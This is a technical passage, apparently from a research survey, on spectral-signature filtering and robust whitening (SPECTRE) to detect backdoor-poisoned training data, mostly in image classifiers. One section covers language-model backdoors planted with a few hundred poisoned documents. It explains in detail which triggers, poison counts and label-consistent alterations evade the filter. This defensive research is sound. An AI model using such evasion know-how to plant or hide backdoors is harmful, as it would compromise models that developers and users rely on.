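The shifts of 4σ for birds and 5.6σ for cats are both smaller than the 8.1σ that the lemma requires. The filter of Tran and colleagues still missed at most seven of 500 poisoned images in any of their attacks on this type of network with "bird" as the target, and at most four in any with "cat". The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter can work even when the shift is smaller.

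Part of the slack comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold even for the worst possible distribution. If both groups were normally distributed with standard deviation σ along the top direction, and that direction ran along Δ, a shift of about 3.4σ would make them ε-spectrally separable with 500 poisoned images.

The rest comes from using σ to limit both how much the groups can overlap along v and how much variance any other direction can have. For birds, the spread within the groups was about 9.5 along the direction of the shift, compared with 16.9 in the direction in which clean birds varied most. The centres were about seven standard deviations apart by the smaller figure, so overlap was hardly a problem. The filter's success depended mainly on whether the shift made its own direction the top singular direction.

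### Predicting the effect of fewer poisoned images

We can use the scatter formula to estimate when that would stop happening, assuming that Δ and the scatter within the groups stay as they were with 500 poisoned images. The factor n_D n_W/n falls from 454.5 to 238.1 with 250 poisoned images, and to 122.0 with 125. The singular value of the poison direction is the square root of the sum of the shift's contribution and the remaining scatter. In the next table, the values for the lower counts are calculated from the published figures, not measured.

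| Poisoned images | Poison direction, birds | Poison direction, cats |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (recorded) | 1,613 | 1,884 |
| 250 (predicted) | 1,264 | 1,462 |
| 125 (predicted) | 1,029 | 1,174 |
| Top direction of the clean images (recorded) | 1,194 | 1,017 |

For birds, the poison direction is still on top with 250 poisoned images, but only by 6%. With 125, it is below the leading direction of the clean birds, and the two cross at about 210. For cats, the shift is larger and the clean images vary less, so the poison direction stays on top down to about 70 poisoned images. The crossing depends on both the trigger and the class, so no single number of poisoned images marks the limit of the method.

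Beyond the crossing, the filter ranks images along a direction in which clean birds differ. The poisoned planes are still as far from the birds as before, but along a direction the filter no longer uses. Reducing the influence of the clean variation, for example by robustly estimating the clean covariance and using it to rescale the data, could make the poison detectable again.

Letting the scatter within the groups shrink in proportion to the number of images lowers the predicted values for birds by less than 2%. The assumption that Δ stays fixed is more doubtful. A network that sees fewer poisoned images may respond less strongly to the trigger, and 250 images were too few to plant either of these backdoors reliably. A weaker response would probably mean a smaller shift, so the real crossings are likely at higher counts than 210 and 70. In a different one-pixel attack, with trucks labelled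 as deer, Hayase and colleagues found that the original filter removed the backdoor with 500 poisoned images but failed with 250 and with 125.

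## Scoring, removing and retraining: the filter and its first results

Tran and colleagues' filter, Algorithm 1 in their paper, takes as input the suspect training set, an untrained network with a chosen layer to supply the representations, and an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. The paper writes this bound as ε, but it also uses ε elsewhere for a fraction, so k is a clearer name.

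The defender begins by training the network on the whole dataset in the ordinary way, poison included (line 2), and starts an empty set S for the examples that will survive (line 3). The next steps repeat for each label. The defender takes the n images with that label (line 5), averages their representations to get R̂ (line 6), and subtracts this average from each one. The results form a matrix M with one row per image and one column per number in the representation (line 7). Line 8 finds v, the top right singular vector of M, which is the top singular direction. Line 9 then gives image i the outlier score

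τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂)·v)²

where R(xᵢ) is the image's representation. The defender discards the 1.5k images with the highest scores (line 10) and adds the rest to S (line 11). Once every label has had its turn, S replaces the training set (line 13), and the defender trains the network again from new random weights (line 14).

Working label by label matters for two reasons. Across the whole dataset, the largest variation is between classes, such as birds and trucks, and it would hide the variation caused by the trigger. The poisoned images also share the target label, so 500 of them make up 9.1% of that class but only 1% of the dataset.

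The second training run starts from random weights because the first network already contains the backdoor, and training it further on clean data would do little to remove a rule about a pixel that no longer appears. The defender can also switch networks at this point. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that a small network can clean the data for a larger one of a different type.

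### Why the score is squared

If v is a top singular vector, so is −v, and a program may return either. Without the square, the poisoned images could therefore appear at either end of the ranking, and the defender wouldn't know which end to remove. The absolute value would give the same ranking, but the square also measures each image's contribution to the variance along v, because the scores of all images with one label add up to the square of the top singular value.

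For the planes labelled as birds, the scores add up to 2.6 million, the square of the recorded singular value of 1,613. If there were 500 poisoned planes, their spread matched that of the birds, and v pointed along the difference between the two groups' means, then the average clean bird would have scored about 130 and the average plane about 3,900. The planes would then make up one eleventh of the images but account for three quarters of the total score.

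Because the score is squared, clean images far from the mean on the side away from the poison also score high. In the graph-paper example, the average bird lies 0.45 units below the overall mean. A bird therefore has to be 3.45 standard deviations above average to lie 3 units above the mean, but only 2.55 below average to lie 3 units below it. Of 5,000 birds, about 27 would lie that far below the mean and only one or two that far above. So most of the high-scoring clean birds are the ones least like planes.

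Squaring stops working when the poisoned images are as numerous as the clean ones, because both groups then lie equally far from the mean. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) reports this case for a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with a 3×3 white square as the trigger. The ranking's AUROC, which is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance), was 0.934 with 500 poisoned images in the target class, 0.811 with 2,500, and 0.545 with 5,000, which was half of the class. With 5,000, the attack succeeded on 97.2% of triggered images.

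Tamang does not explain the collapse, but the equal distances would account for it. The earlier decline, from 0.934 to 0.811, has more to do with the measure. The study replaced each score with the image's rank within its own class, so when poisoned images filled the top third of the target class, they tied with the top third of every clean class. Even a perfect filter would have reached only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78 at the three levels. The real filter came close to the first two figures but fell far short of the third.

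### How many images to discard

With k set at 500, the filter removes 750 images per class. A perfect ranking would require removing only 500, but in practice some clean images rank above some poisoned ones, so the filter removes 250 more to catch poisoned images ranked lower. The factor of 1.5 is a rule of thumb and doesn't follow from the theory, which calls for removing 909 images in the worst case.

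The margin also protects a defender whose estimate is up to a third too low. If an attacker adds 500 images, a defender who assumes 334 still removes 501. A lower estimate leaves poisoned images behind, however good the ranking is. A defender who assumes 250 removes only 375, so at least 125 poisoned images remain. Hayase and colleagues' single-pixel attack succeeded 63% of the time with 125 poisoned images. If the estimate is too high, the filter removes more clean images than necessary.

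Algorithm 1 does not estimate k, and the defender has no trusted data to estimate it from, so users of software implementations have to supply an estimate themselves. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, the *art.defences.detector.poison* module multiplies the expected share of poisoned examples by a second setting. The defaults are 0.33 and 1.5, so anyone who leaves both unchanged will discard about half of every class.

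### What an unknown target label costs

Because the defender doesn't know the target label, they apply line 10 to every class. With k at 500, the filter removes 750 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 7,500 in all. At most 500 of these are poisoned, so at least 7,000 are clean, which is 14% of the clean training set. With k at 250, the filter removes at least 3,500 clean images. A method that first identified the target label could avoid most of these removals, because every image removed from the other nine classes is clean.

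In a class without poison, v is the direction of greatest natural variation, so the filter removes images at the extremes rather than a random sample. These images tend to be unusual, and a network may have few other examples from which to learn what they show.

Qi and colleagues measured how the filter affects a ResNet's accuracy. When trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, the network classified 94.1% of test images correctly. When they ran the filter over the same data and retrained, accuracy fell to 91.3%. The loss was smaller when the filter discarded less data. In three attacks where it removed about 4.4% of the clean images, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points.

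The filter discarded a far larger share of the clean images on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign photographs. When no images were poisoned, it removed 39% of them, and accuracy fell from 97.0% to 94.8%. In the attacks on this dataset, it removed between 18% and 50% of the clean images. This is probably because GTSRB has 43 classes, many of them small. The number of images to remove is set per class, so the filter removes that number 43 times and can discard most of a small class.

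### Computing cost

A reviewer of the 2018 paper asked how much computation the singular value decomposition requires and whether the method could handle large real-world problems. The filter needs only the first singular vector, which a program can find without a full decomposition by repeatedly multiplying a vector by M and its transpose until its direction settles. For a class of 5,500 images with 4,096 numbers each, one round takes about 45 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a network.

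*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) compares the running times of nine detection methods on CIFAR-10. The spectral filter averaged 1.73 minutes on one graphics processor. The fastest method took 1.02 minutes and the slowest 206.

Memory can be a bigger problem than time. Tamang computed a full decomposition of one matrix per class, each with about 5,000 rows and 8,192 columns. The default routine repeatedly ran out of memory on a Windows machine until a different routine replaced it. For most defenders, though, the main burden is that Algorithm 1 trains a network twice.

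### The CIFAR-10 experiments of 2018

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on a ResNet with three groups of five residual units. They chose four pairs of classes by hand, such as planes labelled as birds, and four at random, such as ships labelled as frogs. For each pair they generated random triggers, each a single pixel, an X or an L in a random position and colour. They also used the grey and brown pixels they had chosen by hand. They ran each attack with 250 and with 500 poisoned images.

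After one pass of the filter, they counted the poisoned images that remained, retrained the network, and tested it on 1,000 triggered images from the attack's source class. The results include these runs:

| Attack | Poisoned images added | Success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining | Success on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
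| Planes labelled as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ships labelled as frogs | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Cats labelled as horses | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In the full results, the filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of 36 runs. It missed the most in the first row, where 57 of the 250 poisoned planes remained. The attack's success still fell to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network that had never seen the trigger, because 57 planes were too few for the retrained network to learn the rule. Hayase and colleagues later found that their single-pixel attack became ineffective at around 64 poisoned images. A filter therefore doesn't have to find every poisoned image, as long as it leaves too few for the attack to work.

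The weakly learned backdoors were the hardest to filter. When the number of poisoned planes doubled, the attack grew stronger and the number that escaped the filter fell from 57 to 7. For the cars, it fell from 24 to zero. These runs are not enough to establish that the stronger backdoor caused the drop, because doubling the number of poisoned images also raises their contribution to the variance, even if the mean shift stays the same.

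According to the paper's introduction, the attack's success rate after filtering is within 1% of the rate on a clean network. In one run, however, a horse-to-deer attack succeeded 2.6% of the time after retraining, compared with 1.1% on a clean network. The difference is 15 test images out of 1,000, and only one poisoned image had escaped the filter, so ordinary variation between training runs is a likelier explanation than a surviving backdoor.

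Retraining did not visibly reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy ranged from 92.24% to 93.03% across the 36 runs, compared with 92.67% for the clean network. The tables don't show how many clean images the filter discarded or which classes they came from, so it is hard to compare this result with the losses that Qi and colleagues measured.

### A second architecture

Tran and colleagues repeated the experiment on VGG, with 500 poisoned images in every run. The filter removed all of them in 13 of 18 runs. It again did worst on weak attacks, leaving 23 poisoned images when the attack succeeded 83.5% of the time, 12 at 82.9%, and 9 at 89.8%. It left one poisoned image in one of the remaining runs and two in the other.

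The published results after retraining look unreliable for the two weakest VGG attacks. Their accuracies on ordinary images (92.64% and 92.24%) and attack success rates (2.0% and 0.2%) are identical to those of two ResNet runs with the same target labels, the runs with 250 planes and 250 cars. This looks like a copying error. In the remaining 16 runs, the attack succeeded at most 0.4 percentage points more often than on a clean VGG network.

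### Whether 250 poisoned images are enough

The paper is inconsistent about how much poisoned data an attack needs. Early on, it states that 250 poisoned images, or 5%, are enough for its two example attacks, the plane with the grey pixel and the car with the brown pixel. The experimental section then states that 5% is too few for the same two attacks. A reviewer pointed out the contradiction, but the published version contains both statements.

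The success rate depends on the attack. With 250 poisoned images, 12 of the 18 ResNet attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the other six succeeded between 74.2% and 89.8% of the time. With 500, all but one exceeded 90%, and that one reached 89.8%. The early claim holds for most of the triggers that Tran and colleagues tried, but not for the two pictured beside the claim.

### The reviewers' objections

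Four reviewers assessed Tran and colleagues' paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which published it in 2018. The reviewers praised the idea, but two found the evaluation too narrow. One of these two still rated the paper just below the acceptance threshold after reading the authors' reply.

Both were concerned about natural subgroups within a class, like those in the "mammals" example. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class called "pets". They ran eight attacks with cars labelled as pets and eight with pets labelled as cars.

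The first eight attacks are the more informative test because their clean class is the mixed one. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight, including those from an attack that had succeeded only 89.8% of the time. When the poisoned images were pets, it left at most six of them. After retraining, no attack in either group succeeded more than 0.3% of the time.

The result shows that a mixed class doesn't always hide the poison, but this was an easy test. Cats and dogs look alike in small photographs, and image classifiers often confuse them. Training gives a network no reason to separate subgroups that share a label, but some subgroups differ so much that the network needs separate features to recognise them. Merging planes with frogs would therefore have been a harder test. Tran and colleagues didn't report how far apart the cats and dogs were in the representations, so we can't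 tell how close this test came to the point where a natural split would hide the poison.

The amount of poison may also have helped. The attacks on the merged class again used 5% and 10%. If Tran and colleagues calculated these percentages as before, they added 500 and 1,000 poisoned images to a class of 10,000, which kept the poison's share of the class the same as in the main experiments. But an attacker wouldn't have to add more poisoned images just because the class was bigger.

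After reading the authors' reply, the sceptical reviewer pointed out that a class of dogs varies widely without splitting into separate groups, because breeds of intermediate size fill the gap between Great Danes and chihuahuas. The reviewer wanted tests on classes that do split, and on harmless outliers. Outliers are harder for this filter because a small set of legitimate images far from the rest of its class has the same geometry as a set of poisoned ones, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

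The reviewers also asked for more than one dataset. Later tests on other datasets gave mixed results. In *PiDAn* (2022), the filter discarded the 15% of images with the highest scores, which removed fewer than half of the poisoned images from ImageNet and fewer than 30% from GTSRB. The attacks still had high success rates after retraining. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, found that the filter caught 98% of the poisoned images in a patch attack on GTSRB and cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.2%. The two experiments used different attacks, and in the second the filter also discarded 38% of the clean images. Even on CIFAR-10, the filter failed against some later attacks with 250 poisoned images.

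Two reviewers objected that nobody had tested the filter against an attacker who knows about it and tries to evade it. Tran and colleagues had generated most of their triggers at random and designed none to defeat the filter. They argued that the signature makes evasion difficult, because an undetectable attack would have to keep training from creating one. Their experiments don't show how hard that is. Qi and colleagues later ran the filter against an attack designed to keep poisoned and clean representations close together. The filter found about 1% of the poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time after retraining.

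## When the signature falls below the top direction

The filter can miss poisoned images even when nobody designed them to evade it. When natural differences between the clean images determine the top singular direction, the poisoned images may still differ clearly from the clean ones, but along a direction with less variance, which the filter doesn't use.

In the graph-paper example, if the birds, but not the planes, have a horizontal standard deviation of 3, the top singular direction is horizontal, and the 750 dots farthest from the mean along it are practically all birds. A defender who discards them keeps nearly all the planes, even though the planes' centre is still 5 units above the birds' centre.

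Hayase and colleagues found this pattern in real representations. In an attack with 250 poisoned images, the poisoned images were indistinguishable from the clean ones when plotted along the two directions of greatest variance. The two groups separated along a different pair of directions, where the representations varied less.

In the covariance formula, a shift of length |Δ| adds a variance of ε(1−ε)|Δ|² along its direction. The signature can fall below the top direction when this added variance is small compared with the largest variance of the clean images. The added variance is small when few images are poisoned or the trigger shifts them only a short way, and several triggers can split it between directions. Poisoned images with correct labels may also lie closer to the clean ones, because they show the same kind of object.

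### Measurements on CIFAR-10

Hayase and colleagues tested the original filter with the same type of network and removal budget as Tran and colleagues. In their main experiments, the poisoned images were trucks labelled as deer. The triggers were single pixels or faint periodic patterns, like stripes, across the whole image. In attacks with two or three triggers, each poisoned training image had only one of them, but the test images had them all.

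| Trigger | Poisoned images added | Poisoned images removed | Success before filtering | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 94.2% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 62.7% | 83.4% |
| Two pixels | 500 | 172 | 98.7% | 91.4% |
| Two pixels | 250 | 9 | 88.8% | 81.7% |
| Two pixels | 125 | 0 | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 99.0% | 97.0% |
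| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 90.8% | 36.7% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 61.6% | 34.8% |
| One periodic pattern | 500 | 19 | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| One periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 96.1% | 96.8% |
| One periodic pattern | 125 | 0 | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Two periodic patterns | 500 | 176 | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Two periodic patterns | 250 | 10 | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 88.1% | 86.8% |

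The filter eliminated the backdoor in only one of these 15 attacks. In ten of them, it removed fewer poisoned images than discarding the same number of deer-labelled images at random, which would remove about 68 of 500 poisoned images, 18 of 250, or 5 of 125. It did worse because the poisoned images lay relatively close to the mean along the top direction, like the planes in the graph-paper example, while the most unusual deer lay far from it.

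### Fewer poisoned images

The effect of the number of poisoned images is clearest in the one-pixel attacks. With 500 poisoned images, the filter missed 29, too few to plant the backdoor again. With 250, it missed 147, and the attack worked almost as well as before. With 125, it missed all of them.

Halving the number of poisoned images roughly halves the variance that a given shift adds. With 250 poisoned images, the filter still removed nearly six times as many of them as random removal would have, so the top direction probably pointed partly along the shift. With 125, the top direction apparently followed natural variation among the deer images.

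The number of poisoned images at which this happens depends on the classes. Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack on nine other pairs of classes, with 125 poisoned images in each. In eight of the pairs, the filter removed at most 15 of them. In the ninth, where the poisoned images were birds labeled "dog", it removed 94, and the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time after retraining.

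### How filtering can strengthen a backdoor

In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, the success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4% after filtering. The filter discarded roughly 188 images, all of them clean deer. Losing clean deer can strengthen a backdoor because the poisoned images then make up a larger share of the images labeled "deer", and the network has fewer real deer from which to learn other features.

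But the poison fraction rose only from 2.44% to 2.53%, which seems far too little to explain a rise of 21 percentage points. The discarded deer images were the extreme ones, so losing them may matter more than losing a random sample.

Chance probably accounts for much of the rise. Hayase and colleagues trained one network on each poisoned dataset and retrained once after each defence, and results can vary a lot between runs when there is barely enough poison to plant a backdoor. In the three-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, the filter also removed no poison, yet the backdoor's success rate fell by 27 points. In the eight class pairs where the filter removed at most 15 of 125 poisoned images, the success rate fell in six and rose by at most half a point in the other two. The experiments show that filtering can remove clean data and leave all the poison, but they don't establish that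 it usually strengthens a backdoor.

The fall from 90.8% to 36.7% in the three-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images is also doubtful evidence that the filter helped, because the filter removed none of those images. The full results list 36.7% after filtering both for test images with one pixel and for those with all three, although the rates before filtering were 50.3% and 90.8%. One of the two 36.7% figures may be a copying error.

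### Several triggers

Several triggers can weaken the signature without reducing the total number of poisoned images. Suppose m triggers each appear on an equal share of the poisoned images and shift them by the same distance L, but in directions at right angles to each other. With two or more triggers, the largest variance that the shifts add in any direction is

εL²/m

whereas a single trigger adds ε(1−ε)L². For 500 poisoned images, this is 0.083L² with one trigger, 0.045L² with two and 0.030L² with three. Two triggers on 500 images therefore add about as much variance to any one direction as one trigger on 250 images.

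The pixel results roughly fit this calculation. The filter removed 471 of 500 poisoned images in the one-pixel attack, 172 in the two-pixel attack and 147 in the three-pixel attack. When the one-pixel attack used 250 poisoned images, the filter removed 103. Hayase and colleagues also saw the poisoned images of a two-pixel attack split into several clusters after scaling down the natural variation among the deer images.

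Real shifts are unlikely to be exactly at right angles. All the triggers push the network towards the same label, so their shifts probably share a component, which would make them easier to detect. However, the network sees each trigger on fewer images and may respond to it less strongly, and weaker shifts would be harder to detect.

The periodic patterns don't fit the calculation. Of 500 poisoned images, the filter removed 19 when the attack used one pattern and 176 when it used two. Hayase and colleagues don't explain the difference. Each attack was trained only once, so it could come from how the two networks happened to learn the patterns. In both attacks, enough poisoned images remained for the attack to succeed more than 97% of the time.

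### Triggers that shift the representations less

A backdoor can work well and still have a weak signature. With 125 poisoned images, an attack using one periodic pattern succeeded 91.2% of the time, while a one-pixel attack succeeded 62.7% of the time. Yet with 500 poisoned images, the filter removed 471 from the one-pixel attack and only 19 from the pattern attack.

This limits what a defender can infer from the 2018 results, in which the filter generally missed more poisoned images when the backdoor was weak. An attack succeeds when the trigger moves an image's representation far enough to change the predicted label. Moving it farther doesn't make the attack more successful, but it adds variance and makes the image easier to find. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of how far the trigger moves the representation.

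Hayase and colleagues don't report the length of the mean shift for either trigger. A smaller shift is the simplest explanation for the difference, because the classes and the number of poisoned images were the same. The two networks may also have represented the clean deer differently.

Adding more poison doesn't always make up for a small shift. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral filtering on poisoned code that had no explicit trigger. Even when 20% of the data was poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.34, where 1 means a detector finds all the poison and raises no false alarms.

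### Poisoned images with correct labels

Wrong labels can reveal an attack to a person inspecting the data. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to check 50,000 others, 100 of which were poisoned. Of the 300 images whose labels least matched the classifier's predictions, about 20 were poisoned, and some of those were plainly mislabelled. Label-consistent poisoned images pass this kind of inspection because their labels match what they show.

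Correct labels also make a trigger harder to teach. If a network can already recognise a deer by its shape, training does little to make it associate a pattern in the corner with "deer". When Turner and colleagues only added a trigger to a quarter of the images in the target class, the attack exceeded 50% success for just one of the ten classes. When they first altered the images to make them hard for a network to classify but still recognisable to a person, the attack exceeded 50% success for half the classes with 75 such images.

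These alterations affect the signature in two opposing ways. A poisoned deer image still looks like a deer, so its representation may share more features with those of clean deer than a mislabelled truck's would. But the network also has to rely more on the trigger, which should increase the shift. Turner and colleagues saw this reliance directly when they removed the trigger from the poisoned training images and the network fitted those images' labels badly throughout training.

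Hayase and colleagues ran the original filter on three versions of the attack. Two used small adversarial perturbations, pixel changes calculated to confuse a classifier. The third used a generative network, which produces artificial images, to blend the deer with another class. The table shows how many poisoned images the filter removed.

| Alteration | 500 added | 250 added | 125 added | 62 added |
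|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation with a limit on its total size | 500 | 250 | 1 | 0 |
| Perturbation with a limit on the change to each pixel | 500 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Blend made by a generative network | 500 | 47 | 28 | 0 |

Correct labels alone evidently don't hide poisoned images from the filter. When each attack used 250 poisoned images, the filter removed all of them for both kinds of perturbation, but only 103 of the mislabelled trucks with a one-pixel trigger. In the first row, however, the filter found all 250 poisoned images but only one when the attack used 125, although the attack with 125 still succeeded 84.3% of the time before filtering.

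Such a sharp drop makes sense if the shift and the main natural variation lie in nearly separate directions. The filter uses whichever direction has more variance, so a modest decrease in the number of poisoned images can switch it from a direction that separates the groups almost perfectly to one that hardly separates them. The results for the blended images are consistent with a more gradual switch. With both 250 and 125 poisoned images, the filter removed more of them than random removal would, as it would if the top direction pointed partly along the shift.

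Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested the filter on poisoned images that were correctly labelled and had no visible trigger. They used ten pairs of classes, with 100 poisoned images for each pair. The filter found none of the poisoned images in eight pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two.

### Why Tran and colleagues succeeded with 250 images

Tran and colleagues ran 18 ResNet attacks with 250 poisoned images each, and their filter missed at most 57 in any of them. Hayase and colleagues set out to reproduce the experiment, but their version of the filter missed 147.

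The choice of trigger may explain part of the difference. Hayase and colleagues used one of the pixels from the 2018 experiments, apparently the brown one. Tran and colleagues' own filter did worst on the two attacks with hand-chosen pixels. The other 16 attacks used random triggers, including larger shapes, and the filter missed at most 14 of the 250 poisoned images in each.

The results also depend on the classes, and Tran and colleagues didn't test trucks labelled as deer. Only one pair, ships labelled as frogs, appears in both studies, and its results are similar. Of 500 poisoned images, Hayase and colleagues' filter missed 9, while Tran and colleagues' missed 3 with one trigger and none with another.

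However, the classes alone don't convincingly explain such a consistent difference. In Tran and colleagues' ResNet attacks with 500 poisoned images, their filter missed at most 7. In Hayase and colleagues' nine additional class pairs, the same filter missed between 9 and 305, and retraining brought the success rate below 5% in only three of them. Each attack had succeeded more than 95% of the time before filtering, so these backdoors were not weak.

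Differences in training may account for the rest. Hayase and colleagues modified another implementation of the network to match the one from 2018, but small differences could still change how strongly a network responds to a trigger or how much its clean representations vary. Tran and colleagues had chosen their layer because the filter removed the most poison there in their own networks, and the same depth may have been less suitable for the later ones. Hayase and colleagues suspect that, for some class pairs, clean and poisoned representations merge before this layer.

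Neither paper settles the matter. A direct test would be to train both implementations on the same poisoned images and compare the mean shift with the largest clean variance. Until then, the 2018 success with 250 images is best read as specific to the triggers and networks tested rather than as a general detection limit.

### A fixed number of poisoned examples in a growing dataset

CIFAR-10 is a small dataset, so 250 images are a noticeable share of one of its classes, but 250 documents would be a tiny share of a modern language model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models and found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, while 100 were too few. The trigger was meant to make a model produce gibberish. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only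 0.00016% of the training text.

They found much the same when they fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German whenever a question contained the trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

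The count depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, and the experiments covered only a few simple backdoors. Further clean training weakened some of them, although the backdoor triggered by a file path, described earlier, survived it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the file-path experiment, reports some success even with as little as 0.0005% of the initial training data poisoned.

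A near-constant poison count makes the poison harder for the spectral filter to detect as the dataset grows, because the variance a shift adds is almost proportional to the poison fraction. If the attacker still needs only 250 examples when the dataset becomes 100 times larger, the same shift adds about a hundredth as much variance. The shift would have to be about ten times longer to add as much variance as before.

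The next table applies this to 250 poisoned examples, with the whole dataset as one group because ordinary text has no class labels. The third column uses the published lemma's bound of √(6/ε) times σ. The filter can work below that bound, so the last column uses an easier condition, that the shift alone adds a variance of σ².

| Total examples | Poison fraction | Shift required by the lemma | Shift that adds a variance of σ² |
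|---|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | 4.8% | 11σ | 4.7σ |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 35σ | 14σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 155σ | 63σ |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0025% | 490σ | 200σ |

For comparison, the shifts calculated from Tran and colleagues' figures were 4.0σ for birds and 5.6σ for cats. Those results give no reason to expect a trigger to produce a shift of 63σ, let alone 155σ. Souly and colleagues didn't test a spectral filter, and language models may represent triggers differently from image classifiers. The table therefore shows how demanding detection becomes, not how often it fails.

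A defender could try to raise the poison fraction by dividing the data into smaller groups, for instance by topic or source, and filtering each group separately. If all 250 poisoned examples fell into one group of 5,250, the required shift would return to the value in the first row. If they were spread evenly over the groups, each group would have the same poison fraction as the whole dataset, and the required shift would not decrease.

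## Recovering a hidden signature by robust whitening

When natural variation determines the top singular direction, the original filter ranks images by differences that have nothing to do with the trigger. Whitening can correct this by rescaling the representations so that the clean images vary equally in every direction. Any direction with extra variance then points towards the poisoned images. But whitening requires the covariance of the clean images, and the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) uses robust statistics to estimate the clean covariance from this mixture.

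SPECTRE changes only how the defender finds the poisoned images between the first training run and the final retraining. It projects the representations of one class onto their k leading singular directions, estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data there, whitens every representation with these estimates and gives each image an outlier score. The defender then discards the images with the highest scores, using the same removal budget as the original filter.

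### Whitening in two dimensions

Suppose the clean points have a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically. Poisoned points make up 5% of the total and have the same variances, but their centre lies 6 units higher. By the covariance formula, this shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 6², or 1.71, to the vertical variance.

| Rescaling | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
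| None | 100 | 2.71 | Horizontal |
| By the clean covariance | 1 | 2.71 | Vertical |
| By the covariance of the mixture | 1 | 1 | None |

Without rescaling, the filter ranks points by their horizontal position, which does not distinguish poisoned points from clean ones, so using it to discard 7.5% of all points removes about 7.5% of the poisoned ones, the same as discarding at random.

To whiten by the clean covariance, the defender divides each coordinate by its clean standard deviation, which is 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. This leaves the vertical gap unchanged and shrinks the horizontal variation that had hidden it. The poisoned centre is now 6 standard deviations from the clean centre along the top direction, so discarding 7.5% of the points removes nearly all the poison.

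If the defender instead uses the covariance of the mixture, the vertical divisor is √2.71, or about 1.65, and both variances become 1. The same happens in any number of dimensions, because whitening a dataset by its own covariance makes the variance equal in every direction. The poison inflates the divisor, so the defender needs a robust covariance estimate, meaning one that describes the clean points even though poisoned ones are present.

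### Estimating the clean covariance

The covariance of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a class of roughly 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first projects the data onto the k leading directions of the mixture, which reduces the number of entries to 1,275 when k = 50. The projection can lose the signature if the signature's direction ranks below the top k. Hayase and colleagues also tried estimating the leading directions robustly, but it didn't improve the results.

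The covariance estimate comes from an algorithm that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues published in 2017. It first pairs up the images at random and replaces each pair with the difference between its two representations, divided by √2. For clean images, these differences average zero and have the same covariance as the original representations, so the algorithm doesn't need the clean mean. However, one poisoned image contaminates a whole pair, so if 5% of the images are poisoned, nearly 10% of the pairs are.

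The algorithm then checks whether the differences are distributed like a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, in which the covariance determines the variance of any squared coordinate. In the two-dimensional example, a Gaussian cloud with a vertical variance of 2.71 would have squared vertical values with a variance of 2 × 2.71², or about 15. The actual variance of the squared values is about 37, because a few pairs lie much farther out than the rest. The algorithm looks for the quadratic function of the coordinates whose variance most exceeds what a Gaussian cloud would give, drops the points where that function has the most extreme values, and recalculates. When no quadratic function varies much more than it would in a Gaussian cloud, the algorithm uses the covariance of the remaining points as its estimate.

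After estimating the covariance, the algorithm estimates the mean in a similar way, by dropping points too far out along the top eigenvector. Dropping points in these steps affects only the estimates, and SPECTRE still whitens and scores every image in the class.

In an attack with three single-pixel triggers and 500 poisoned images, Hayase and colleagues compared whitening by the robust covariance estimate with whitening by the true covariance of the clean images. Both made the poisoned images separable from the clean ones along the leading directions.

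### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, the defender could score images along the top direction alone, as Tran and colleagues did. But poisoned images may stand out in several directions at once, especially if the attacker uses several triggers. SPECTRE therefore uses a weighted score, adapted from the earlier work on quantum entropy scoring. Let h̃ᵢ be the whitened representation of image i, and let Σ̃ be the average of h̃ᵢh̃ᵢᵀ over all n images in the class. The score is

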